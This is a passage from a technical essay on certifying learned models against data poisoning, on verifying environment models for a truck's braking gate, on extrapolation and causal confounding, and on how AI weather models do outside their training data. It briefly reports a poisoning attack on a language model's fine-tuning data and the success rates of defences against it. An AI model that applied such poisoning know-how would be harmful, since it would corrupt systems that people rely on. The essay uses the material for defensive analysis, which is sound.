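If the images are trustworthy, every model can learn general visual features from all of them and use labels only from its own part. On CIFAR-10, this raised the certified size from 9 to 392 and improved accuracy. A firm that has signed sensor readings but gets its labels from an outside contractor might benefit similarly.

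The certified size can't exceed half the number of models, but using more models leaves less data for each. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 reduced accuracy from 70.2% to 55.7%, and the certified size fell from 9 to 5 because the weaker models agreed less often. These sizes are small compared with known attacks. Hu and colleagues altered 500 transitions in a robot's world model, which would count as 1,000 additions and deletions.

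A certificate also guarantees only that the attack did not change the answer, which may still be wrong. If all 50 braking models learned from logs with the same calibration error, they could all agree on a false stopping distance, and unanimous agreement gives the largest certificate.

Unlike the sampling bound, the voting guarantee doesn't need independent records. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to networks of linked items, provided that each item's assignment to a part doesn't depend on other items an attacker could change. Other work tries to certify models against larger attacks. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each record in several models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates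 how hard it is to change each model's vote, instead of assuming that one changed label always flips it. Under this calculation, a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than many small ones when the models were robust. The calculation covers only label changes and works only for very wide neural networks.

If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, such improvements have a limit, because voting with the most data-efficient models is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Voting can still do better in practice than its certificates guarantee. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attacker manipulated 10% of the data used to adjust a language model. When the attack targeted Starbucks, it succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.6% of the time against a vote of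 20 models.

### Certificates for agents that act in sequence

In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) extended voting to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) entirely from recorded trajectories. They trained 50 policies on separate sets of trajectories and had them vote at every step. In Freeway, a video game about crossing a road, the chosen action would stay the same despite changes to about 17 trajectories on average. The figure was about 2 in the game Breakout and 5 to 8 in a highway driving simulator. Even the highest number of changed trajectories that an action could withstand in Freeway was only 0.02% of the 121,892 recorded.

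Wu and colleagues also tried counting votes from the last four steps together. This made decisions slightly more robust in Freeway, where the right action seldom changes. On the simulated highway, it cut the average reward from 28.9 under ordinary training to 13.4, probably because a driver has to react faster. A variant that adjusted the number of steps took 79 seconds to play a Freeway episode with 50 policies, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single policy. That might be too slow for a gate that must approve braking in a fraction of a second.

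These certificates cover policies, whereas a gate relies on an environment model. But the gate also chooses between a few options, so 50 environment models could vote on its decision using the same method. The gate could then refuse any action if changing fewer than, say, ten records could overturn its approval.

Liu and colleagues use a different method, taken from differential privacy, a technique for protecting people whose details are in a dataset. They add random noise during training so that no small group of records can have much influence on the result. If the agent's expected reward without an attack is $J$, and rewards lie between 0 and $b$, its expected reward under attack is at least

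$$e^{-\kappa}(J - b\lambda).$$

Both $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ grow with the number of altered records and shrink as the noise increases. For example, with $\kappa = 0.5$ and a negligible $\lambda$, the agent keeps at least 61% of its reward.

In Freeway, Liu and colleagues could guarantee that the agent would lose less than half its reward with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, and they report 0.008% for COPA. These percentages exaggerate a real improvement. Their dataset had 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 of them, while 0.008% is about 10 if it refers to COPA's own, much larger dataset. The noise also reduced the average score in Freeway from 20.1 to 16.0 at the strongest setting, and one learning method's score in Breakout from 389 to 103. Unlike COPA, the method works when outcomes are random and actions are continuous, as they are in braking.

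Liu and colleagues provide separate certificates for attacks during collection, which can affect whole trajectories, and for later changes to individual transitions. Signing data at capture blocks the later changes, so a firm that checks signatures mainly needs the certificate for attacks during collection.

### Intervals that a verifier can use

A formal verifier can also use sampling bounds directly. Engineers often describe a system as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. An interval Markov decision process replaces each probability with a range taken from the data. The verifier calculates the result for the most harmful probabilities within those ranges, so an approval holds for every model whose probabilities fall within them.

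Suppose the truck's main brakes failed to stop it within the gap in 1% of 10,000 recorded stops, and an emergency swerve failed in 2% of 10,000 trials. The gate approves a manoeuvre only if the chance that both fail is below 0.15%.

| Assumption about the records | Brakes overrun | Swerve fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rates are exact | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Genuine, with sampling error | up to 2.95% | up to 3.95% | up to 0.117% |
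| Up to 1% altered | up to 3.95% | up to 4.95% | up to 0.196% |

If the records are genuine, the gate can approve the manoeuvre. If 1% of them might be false, it must refuse, even though the recorded data is the same. The probability that both intervals hold is at least 99.8%. The calculation also assumes that the trials measured how often the swerve fails after the brakes have overrun. If a slippery patch makes both fail, trials on a good surface would give the wrong figure.

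A realistic model has many such probabilities, and the intervals must all hold at once. With 1,000 probabilities and 10,000 records for each, the margin grows only from 1.95 to 2.69 percentage points. It is harder to collect the ten million records this requires, because extra records of common manoeuvres can't make up for a lack of records of rare ones.

Statistical model checking automates this kind of analysis for systems with unknown probabilities. Its guarantees are often "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning the answer is close to the truth with high probability. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives such guarantees for whether a system can reach a given state, with no limit on the number of steps. It reports reasonably precise results within minutes in many cases, whereas earlier methods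 with such guarantees could need longer than the age of the universe even for a handful of states.

Their method requires a minimum probability for any possible transition, known in advance. If every possible outcome has at least a 1% chance, the probability of missing a particular one in 1,000 tries is at most about 0.004%. If an outcome can be rarer than the stated minimum, the verifier may wrongly treat it as impossible. Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, extend the approach to long-run averages, such as a truck's average delay. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) gets more precise probabilities from the same data. Its data comes from simulations, which engineers can usually repeat as often as they need, whereas a haulage firm can't so easily get more data on emergency stops.

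For learned models with many continuous variables, an engineer first has to group similar situations into states, which introduces another error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* notes that current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored every state. It proposes updating the estimates while the agent works. It also points to safe policy improvement, in which an agent keeps a set of models that fit its data and changes its behaviour only if all of them predict an improvement. This method works for small systems whose states are listed explicitly, but it needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale to general systems.

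### How errors add up over many steps

A guarantee weakens quickly when a plan depends on many predictions. If each prediction has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, whatever happened before, the chance that $n$ in a row are all correct is at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$, a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues. For 100 predictions with at most a 1% chance of error each, that is about 37%. The real chance may be much higher, and many errors do no harm, but the gate can use only the guaranteed 37%.

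In the earlier example of 10,000 stops without an overrun, the guarantee depends heavily on the integrity of the records. If the records are genuine, the upper limit on the overrun rate is 0.07%. The chance of 100 further stops without an overrun is then at least about 93%, provided those stops are independent and come from the same mix of conditions. If 1% of the records may be false, the limit rises to 1.35% and the guaranteed chance falls to about 26%.

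Numerical errors can accumulate as well. Suppose each prediction adds up to 1 cm of error to the truck's position, and the system multiplies any existing error by a factor $L$ at each step. After $n$ steps, the error in metres can reach

$$0.01 \times \frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}.$$

With $L = 1.1$, the prediction error can reach 11.6 m after 50 steps. If the truck's controller corrects deviations so that $L = 0.9$, the error never exceeds 10 cm. A fresh sensor measurement also removes accumulated error, which is a good reason to replan every few steps.

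*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* suggests using the measured error to limit how far ahead an agent may plan. With a 1% chance of error per step and a required guarantee of 90%, the truck's gate could approve plans of up to 10 steps, because the guarantee is 90.4% at 10 steps and 89.5% at 11.

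## Why clean data does not settle what happens outside its range

All the error limits calculated for the truck assume that new stops come from the same mix of conditions as the recorded ones. On the first icy morning this stops being true. The truck is travelling at 50 km/h with a 30 m gap ahead, and the friction coefficient has fallen from 0.7 to 0.1. The environment model still predicts 14 m, so the gate approves. The true stopping distance is

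$$d = \frac{13.89^2}{2 \times 0.1 \times 9.81} \approx 98 \text{ m}.$$

The truck is still travelling at about 42 km/h at the end of the 30 m gap, even though every log used to train the model was genuine and the gate compared its two numbers correctly.

### Two formulas that fit every record

The friction-free formula, $d = 0.073\,v^2$, fits the dry-road logs as well as the full formula, $d = v^2/(2\mu g)$. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after seeing the records are

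$$\frac{P(\text{full} \mid \text{records})}{P(\text{friction-free} \mid \text{records})} = \frac{P(\text{records} \mid \text{full})}{P(\text{records} \mid \text{friction-free})} \times \frac{P(\text{full})}{P(\text{friction-free})}.$$

Both formulas make the records equally probable, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Facts about custody don't change them either, because a valid signature on a dry-road log and a matching Merkle root are both just as likely whether or not ice lengthens a stop. Another million signed dry-road logs would also leave the fraction at 1.

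Any engineer would still choose the full formula, but that choice rests on knowledge of friction, which enters through the starting odds. A neural network has that knowledge only if somebody builds it in. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how the same training data and model design can produce many different predictors with equally good scores on held-out data, just as both formulas would pass a test on dry-road stops the firm had held back. Training returns an arbitrary one of these predictors, and they often behave very differently in use.

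*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring this problem by counting the ways to fit the data that give different predictions outside it. The firm could train several networks and compare their predictions for ice. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement would be much weaker evidence, because networks with no friction reading among their inputs could all predict 14 m.

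### The no-free-lunch theorem and its limits

More generally, the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other when averaged over all possible worlds. Suppose the logs cover only asphalt, and the firm wants to know whether the truck will stop in time on ice and on gravel. If all four possible combinations of answers are equally likely, any pair of predictions will be right about one of the two surfaces on average, whether it comes from a sophisticated network or from coin flips.

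The result depends on treating all possibilities as equally likely. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a more general formula, in which a learner's performance depends on an inner product of two vectors, each with an entry for every function the learner might have to predict. Roughly, one vector describes how likely each function is in the world, and the other describes how the learner's guesses relate to that function. A learner does well if the two vectors are aligned.

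In the real world, some functions do seem more likely than others. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) argues that a single preference for simple explanations can succeed on every problem whose data has enough structure to be compressible. So the theorem doesn't show that learning beyond the data is hopeless, but experiments are needed to find out how well real networks do it.

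But a preference for simplicity gives the wrong answer for the truck. On dry-road logs, the friction-free formula is the simpler of the two, so a learner with this preference will keep it until an icy stop contradicts it. It may make few mistakes in the long run, but for the gate a single mistake can be fatal.

### How far smoothness reaches

One assumption that does allow a step beyond the data is smoothness, the idea that similar situations have similar outcomes. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. Let $f(x)$ be the true outcome for a state and action $x$, and $g(x)$ the model's prediction. Suppose that tests at a covered point $x_0$ found an error of $e$, and that the new point $x$ is a distance $r$ away. Then

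$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_0)| + |f(x_0) - g(x_0)| + |g(x_0) - g(x)| \le e + (L + L')\,r,$$

where $L$ is the world's constant and $L'$ the model's. Between the two points, the true outcome can move by at most $Lr$ and the prediction by at most $L'r$. In the worst case, they move in opposite directions.

The bound is useful for small steps outside the logged range. Suppose the logs cover dry-road stops up to 50 km/h with an error of at most 0.5 m, and the gate must evaluate a stop from 54 km/h, which is 1.1 m/s faster. In this range, the true and predicted stopping distances each rise by at most 2.2 m for each extra metre per second, so the error grows by at most 4.4 m. The error at 54 km/h is then at most $0.5 + 4.4 \times 1.1 \approx 5.3$ m. The model predicts 16.4 m, so the truck needs no more than 21.7 m, and the gate can safely approve a 30 m gap.

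*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to robots. It uses the Lipschitz constant of the error $f - g$, which is never more than $L + L'$ and is much smaller when the model follows the world closely. The planner keeps to a trusted domain, the set of points within a fixed distance of the training data. In a simple two-dimensional simulation, the system strayed from the plan by at most 0.199 units, within the guaranteed 0.215. With a planner that ignored the domain, it strayed by 8.7 units on average. A follow-up, *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021), lets the bound vary from place to place, so that plans can stay where the model is most accurate.

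The firm can obtain $L'$ by analysing the model. Computing it exactly for a deep network is NP-hard, as *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes, so no known method is fast in all cases. But an upper limit is enough. The simplest is the product of the constants of the network's layers, which is often far too high. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews better methods, including ECLipsE, which gives fairly tight limits without needing more memory for deeper networks.

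The constant $L$ is a property of the environment. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that if some inputs remain unsampled, the steepest change may lie among them, so data can support only a lower bound on $L$. The rule in *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) likewise uses the smallest constant consistent with the data so far.

Knuth and colleagues try to overestimate the true Lipschitz constant by measuring the steepest slopes among many random pairs of points and using statistics to estimate the maximum possible slope. They set a confidence of 97.5% for each of three constants, or about 93% for all three together. These confidence levels are exact only with unlimited samples. The samples also come from inside the trusted domain, and the constant can be larger outside it. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*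 (2026), such estimates for networks provide no formal certificate.

A constant estimated from dry roads would be disastrous for the truck. Suppose the firm installs friction sensors and finds that friction on its dry roads ranges from 0.65 to 0.75. At 50 km/h, the stopping distance in that range changes by at most about 23 m per unit of friction. The model that ignores friction predicts 14 m everywhere, so its $L'$ for friction is zero, and its error at 0.65 is 1.1 m. Ice has a friction of 0.1, which is 0.55 below the nearest data, so the bound on the error is $1.1 + 23 \times 0.55 \approx 14$ m. Adding this to the predicted 14 m gives a stopping distance of at most 28 m, so the gate approves the 30 m gap.

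Between dry road and ice, the true slope reaches about 980 m per unit of friction. If the bound used that slope as its constant, the gate would refuse on ice, but also on any road whose friction was more than about 0.015 below the recorded range. A constant large enough to be safe can therefore make the bound almost useless, and lowering it so that the gate accepts more roads can make the bound false.

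The bound also fails if the data omits a variable that matters. If the logs record speed but not friction, an icy stop from 50 km/h is at distance zero from a dry stop from the same speed, so the formula gives an error of at most $e$. In logs from both dry and icy roads, two stops with the same recorded speed but very different lengths would reveal the omission, but logs from dry roads alone contain no such pair.

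### Known physics and stable mechanisms

Physical knowledge can support predictions much further outside the data than an assumption of smoothness can. If the firm trusts the full formula, it needs no data from icy stops, because a friction reading of 0.1 gives a stopping distance of 98 m and the gate blocks the action. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that scientists can calculate what an action would do where they have worked out the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics.

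The firm can measure friction on its own roads, but, as with smoothness, it also has to rely on assumptions. It has to assume that the formula still holds on ice and that the truck can measure the friction there before it brakes. The formula is also far more sensitive to errors on ice. Overestimating friction by 0.05 adds 1.1 m to the stopping distance when the estimate is 0.7, but raises it from 98 m to 197 m when the estimate is 0.1.

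Invariance is the assumption that the same mechanism operates in different places. If the relation between speed and stopping distance is the same at 50 depots, it seems reasonable to expect it at another. But this agreement is evidence about ice only if the depots differed in friction. If all 50 have dry roads, a formula that leaves out friction holds at every one of them.

*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) examines a similar problem in health records, which mix patients' biology with each hospital's practices. It points out that "the same biological mechanism at every site" is a claim about what would happen under intervention, and shows that in its setting the records can't determine whether the claim is true. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) suggests that learning what stays the same across settings may require the ability to intervene.

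### When plentiful logs mislead about actions

Collecting logs in winter might not solve the truck's problem. Drivers slow down on ice, and if they always do, the firm will have thousands of icy stops from 20 km/h and none from 50. Collecting more data under the same behaviour policy would not add the dangerous combination of ice and high speed.

Even when a few drivers are reckless, the logs can mislead. Suppose the firm records 2,000 stops, half of them on ice:

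| Speed before braking | Stops on dry road | Stops on ice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 10 | 990 |
| 50 km/h | 990 | 10 |

At 20 km/h, the truck stops within 30 m on either surface, since even on ice it needs only about 16 m. At 50 km/h, it does so only on dry road. If the logs omit the surface, they show that 99% of stops from 50 km/h took less than 30 m. But if the control software drove at 50 km/h every day, the truck would stop in time on only half of them. With $do$ again marking an intervention,

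$$P(\text{stops in time} \mid v = 50) = 0.99, \qquad P(\text{stops in time} \mid do(v = 50)) = 0.5.$$

Ice is a confounder here, a hidden cause of both the driver's choice and the outcome. More logs of the same kind would make the 99% estimate more precise but would not remove the confounding.

Confounding can make a harmful action look helpful. In an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. If everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did. The doctors had mostly prescribed it for a symptom that occurs only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helped those patients but harmed the rest.

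The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three layers: what one would see, what would happen if one acted, and what would have happened if one had acted differently. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a causal hierarchy theorem, which says that data from one layer almost always leaves some questions at a higher layer unanswered. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, show that the step from seeing to acting has no exceptions, so without assumptions, passive observation never determines the effects of all possible actions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which the missing information grows with the square of the number of variables, even with infinite observational data.

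These theorems concern what can be known without assumptions, and they don't rule out learning a particular effect with the help of some causal knowledge. If the firm records the surface and knows that nothing else affects both speed and outcome, it can work out the success rate on each surface and weight the rates by how common the surfaces are:

$$P(\text{stops in time} \mid do(v = 50)) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5.$$

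This works only because ten drivers went fast on ice. If none had, there would be no success rate for the second term.

Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, show how the problem arises in learned environment models. By their rule, information acts as a confounder if the behaviour policy used it to choose an action but the model doesn't receive it. In their example, an agent in a forest is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly. Hugging the teddy earns 1 point and hugging the grizzly loses half a point, so an agent that commits to hugging without knowing which it will meet earns 0.25 on average. But if the agent has mostly hugged teddies and run from grizzlies, a model that receives only its actions and rewards will learn that hugging in the forest is worth nearly 1. A planner using this model would choose the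 forest over staying at home for 0.6 points, although even the best behaviour in the forest earns only 0.5 on average.

Some ways of collecting data avoid this. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that observed frequencies can mislead an agent about the effects of its actions only when it learns from another policy's old logs and can't observe everything relevant in its environment. The haulage firm's model meets both conditions if it learns from logs of human drivers and has no friction sensor.

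### What records of the collection method can add

The best reply in defense of provenance is that a good record can document how each action was chosen as well as who had custody of the data, and this is evidence about whether the logs are confounded. Suppose the firm hires an icy test track and randomly picks a speed of 20 or 50 km/h for each run. It publishes a hash of the random seed beforehand and signs the results of every run. If all the logged speeds match the random draws, it would be very hard to believe that the drivers picked the speeds to suit the ice.

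Bareinboim and colleagues describe randomisation as replacing the usual causes of an action with a random source unrelated to anything else in the system. With speed randomised, the firm would observe what each speed causes on that track. In about half the runs the truck would take roughly 98 m to stop, which would refute the friction-free formula.

Integrity still matters in such a trial, because randomisation does not protect the results if someone deletes the runs that ended badly. An auditor can use the published seed and a chained log to check that every planned run has a result.

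Outside a test track, the firm can't order drivers to go fast on ice at random, but it can record what the behaviour policy acted on. Rezende and colleagues recommend giving the model a variable that carries all the influence of the agent's internal state on its action. This is practical for a software controller, because the firm can log all its inputs and action probabilities. A human driver, however, may slow down because the road glitters, which no log will record. *BECAUSE* (2024) proposes a mathematical way to remove such hidden influences, but it requires assumptions about how the environment behaves.

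So the reply succeeds for the conditions of the trial. Collection records can justify reading logged frequencies as the effects of actions, which a signature alone cannot do, but they don't show what those actions would do in untried conditions. If the firm randomised braking only on dry road, it would learn the effects of braking there, and both formulas would still fit. A trial on the icy track applies to the ice, truck and tyres used, and applying its results to a mountain pass means assuming that the same mechanism operates there. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes a similar limit in the work of Rezende and colleagues, whose models cope with a change of policy but who leave robustness to other changes in the environment for future work.

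Good records can help an engineer judge that assumption. If they give the ice temperature, the tyre wear and the calibration of the friction sensor, the engineer can compare the track with the pass. They can also refute a bad assumption. A single authentic stop of 98 m at friction 0.1 rules out the friction-free formula and any smoothness constant below about 150 m per unit of friction, but it sets no upper limit on the constant. On melting ice with a friction of 0.05, the truck would need 98 m more to stop, and the firm could know this only from the physical formula or a further trial.

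## Tests of models trained on clean data in conditions they had not seen

Authentic logs of driving on dry roads don't by themselves determine what a model predicts on ice, though a real network's inductive biases might happen to lead it to correct predictions there. Researchers have tested how networks handle unfamiliar conditions using weather, planetary orbits and videos of moving objects. They knew where the training data came from, and nobody had tampered with it, so bad provenance can't explain the models' failures.

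### A weather archive that is partly model output

An AI weather model is an environment model that takes no action as input. It uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict the state a few hours later, typically six, then predicts the next state from that prediction. Many of these models learn from ERA5, a public archive from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It describes the global atmosphere over several decades on a grid with points 0.25 degrees apart, about 28 km at the equator.

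ECMWF produced the ERA5 reanalysis by running a physics-based weather model through the past and repeatedly correcting it to fit observations. This gives a value for every variable at every grid point, including places where nobody took a measurement. The corrections are relatively small, according to *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The data are therefore partly model output, and some of their errors are systematic. For example, ERA5 understates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*). A matching hash would confirm that a developer had downloaded the genuine archive, but the strongest cyclone winds in it would still be too weak.

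### Training without strong cyclones

A gray swan is a weather event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains no example. To create artificial gray swans, Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones from ERA5 and trained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on the rest. Cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower, so they removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, roughly Category 3 and above on the five-point hurricane scale. They then tested the model on 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

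Removing all strong cyclones took out a quarter of the training data, so Sun and colleagues made a control version by removing the same amount at random while keeping every strong cyclone. They made two more versions, each without the strong cyclones from one ocean. They trained five networks on each version, starting from different random weights.

| What the training data lacked | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
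|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, with every strong cyclone kept | About the same |
| Strong cyclones everywhere in the tropics | Far too weak, with pressure barely falling below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Well below 970 hPa for many western Pacific storms, and as good as with full data for 3 of 13 |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Well below 970 hPa for many North Atlantic storms |

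Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day in 2023, illustrates the failure. For each version of the model, Sun and colleagues ran 255 forecasts of Lee, using five networks and 51 slightly different starting states. With the full training data, almost all the forecasts reached Category 5 pressure, about a day late. Without strong cyclones in the training data, every forecast had Lee weaken at first and then recover slowly, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Forecasters run many versions of a forecast because disagreement between them signals uncertainty, but these 255 forecasts all wrongly predicted a moderate storm.

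When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken towards the range of strengths in that data.

An ordinary evaluation would not have revealed any of this. The networks trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones, and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms. Checking the range of pressures in the training data would not have revealed the problem either, because the data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressure as low as in a Category 5 cyclone. Wind and pressure are related differently in those storms because they draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water.

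Sun and colleagues tested one model on one kind of event. They chose the model partly because it takes relatively little compute to train, though each network still took about a week on four A100 processors. They expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because those models learn in the same basic way, but they call this speculation.

### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

A storm in April 2024 provided a natural test. According to ERA5, an area of 100 by 100 km around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two newer AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, nevertheless forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. GraphCast still forecast over 40 mm eight days ahead. ECMWF found that its own physics-based model had also forecast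 the event quite accurately.

The AI models predicted nearly twice the maximum rainfall recorded in Dubai, but their training data included many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. Sun and colleagues call the Dubai storm a regional gray swan, unprecedented in one place but not in the world. They propose that the models succeeded by "translocation", applying to Dubai what they had learned from similar storms in other regions, rather than by extrapolating.

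In one test, researchers trained the finished GraphCast further on altered data. They left the records around Dubai unchanged but capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in similar storms everywhere else. The new model's rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, but the model still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly.

This is good evidence that the original forecast depended on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the cap replaces heavy storms with false examples in which such storms never bring more than 30 mm, rather than just removing them. GraphCast uses the same weights for every region, so it could apply what it learned from those examples to Dubai as well. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be able to extrapolate somewhat.

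In the same experiment, altered records from other countries spoiled the forecast for Dubai, even though every record from Dubai was genuine. The model's global accuracy over 72 test forecasts hardly changed.

GraphCast also failed on storms well inside its training range. For the five heaviest storms of this type in 2020–2023, each with 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. One cause is smoothing. When a network can't predict exactly where a small patch of heavy rain will fall, training penalizes a misplaced forecast twice, for the rain it predicted and for the rain it missed, so the network learns to spread the rain thinly. FuXi, a third model, forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall at five days to smoothing, not to the rarity of the event.

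Every forecast was scored against ERA5, whose rainfall has known shortcomings, mainly because its grid is coarse and ECMWF didn't feed the relevant observations directly into it. The results therefore show how well the models forecast ERA5's rainfall for the storm, which may differ from the rain that fell.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, consistently beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and other AI models on extremes that broke records. One might expect this result, because the equations of atmospheric motion still apply when weather breaks a record, whereas a network has only past weather to learn from.

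Several later papers dispute how much this shows. The AI models in that comparison give a single forecast, which training pushes towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a weather pattern has a 90% chance of producing 35°C and a 10% chance of producing a record 45°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean, 36°C, which is 9 degrees too low on a record day. A forecaster who always predicted 45°C would be exactly right on record days and 10 degrees too high on all the others, but would come first in a test that counted only record days.

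*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that HRES predicts records much more often than the AI models do, so it usually scores better when the test includes only extremes that happened, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues. When false alarms count more heavily than misses, the AI models generally score better. After separating out calibration errors, the paper finds that all the models' forecasts contain similar amounts of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) rates GraphCast and FuXi as the most informative in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds.

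Newer AI models produce many possible outcomes instead of one average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on extreme heat over land. The AI models did better in every region and at every lead time examined, and missed fewer heat records. Weather station measurements confirmed the result, so errors in ERA5 can't account for it. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports a similar advantage for most variables and lead times, even for conditions beyond local historical records.

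These results weaken any general claim that AI models fail at records. They don't demonstrate extrapolation beyond the training data, though, because the records are local. A temperature that breaks the record in one town may be common in another with similar weather, so a model could succeed by translocation, as in Dubai. Demonstrating extrapolation would require success on events stronger than any similar event in the worldwide training data. Zhang and colleagues' result doesn't show that AI models can't extrapolate either, since their scoring would favour HRES even over a model with equally informative forecasts.

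### Better storm tracks with weak winds

Chalumeau and colleagues tested probabilistic models on tropical cyclones, the type of event that FourCastNet could not extrapolate to. They compared FGN and GenCast, both from Google DeepMind, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the storms of 2025. They scored each model by how densely its predicted positions clustered around the storm's actual position. FGN beat the ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast beat it on 78%. These percentages exclude another 12 storms for which at least one model produced too few forecasts with an identifiable cyclone.

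The two AI models, FGN and GenCast, still made the peak winds too weak compared with HRES-fc0, the estimate of the current atmosphere from which ECMWF starts its operational forecasts. The physics-based ensemble's peak winds stayed within 10% of HRES-fc0's on average. ERA5's winds were even weaker than those of either AI model. Developers had trained both models on ERA5 and then fine-tuned them on HRES-fc0, yet the storms they predict remain closer in strength to ERA5's. The models seem to have inherited this error from a well-documented source, but Chalumeau and colleagues caution that a resemblance to the earlier training data doesn't prove that it caused the weak winds.

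*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* provides some support for that explanation. It presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as on analyses of the atmosphere. The model predicts storm intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based model, even though its input grid is coarser than those of global models. Its advantage seems to come from better records of how strong storms really were rather than from finer detail.

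Despite the errors in its winds, FGN largely reproduced the tendency of cyclones with lower central pressure to have stronger winds. The rank correlation between pressure and wind speed was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.88 in HRES-fc0. A model can reproduce this relationship and still underestimate the intensity of every storm.

### Which weather tests left the training range

Most of these tests used dates after the training period, which doesn't guarantee that the conditions were new. Many of the 2025 cyclones, for example, resembled storms already in ERA5.

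| Test | Outside the training range? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Category 5 storms, strong tropical cyclones withheld everywhere | Yes | Failure, with no warning from the ensemble |
| Category 5 storms, strong cyclones withheld in one ocean | Only for that ocean | Partial success |
| Dubai's rainfall | Only for that region | Success for GraphCast and AIFS |
| Record-breaking weather | Locally; not shown worldwide | Depends on the scoring and on the type of AI model |
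| Cyclones of 2025 | Not by design | Better positions, weak peak winds |
| Five heaviest storms of Dubai's type, 2020–2023 | No | Serious underestimates |

Only the first test clearly went beyond the range of similar cases in the training data. The researchers created that gap themselves and trained each network from scratch, so the test is strong evidence about FourCastNet, but it is a narrow basis for conclusions about newer models.

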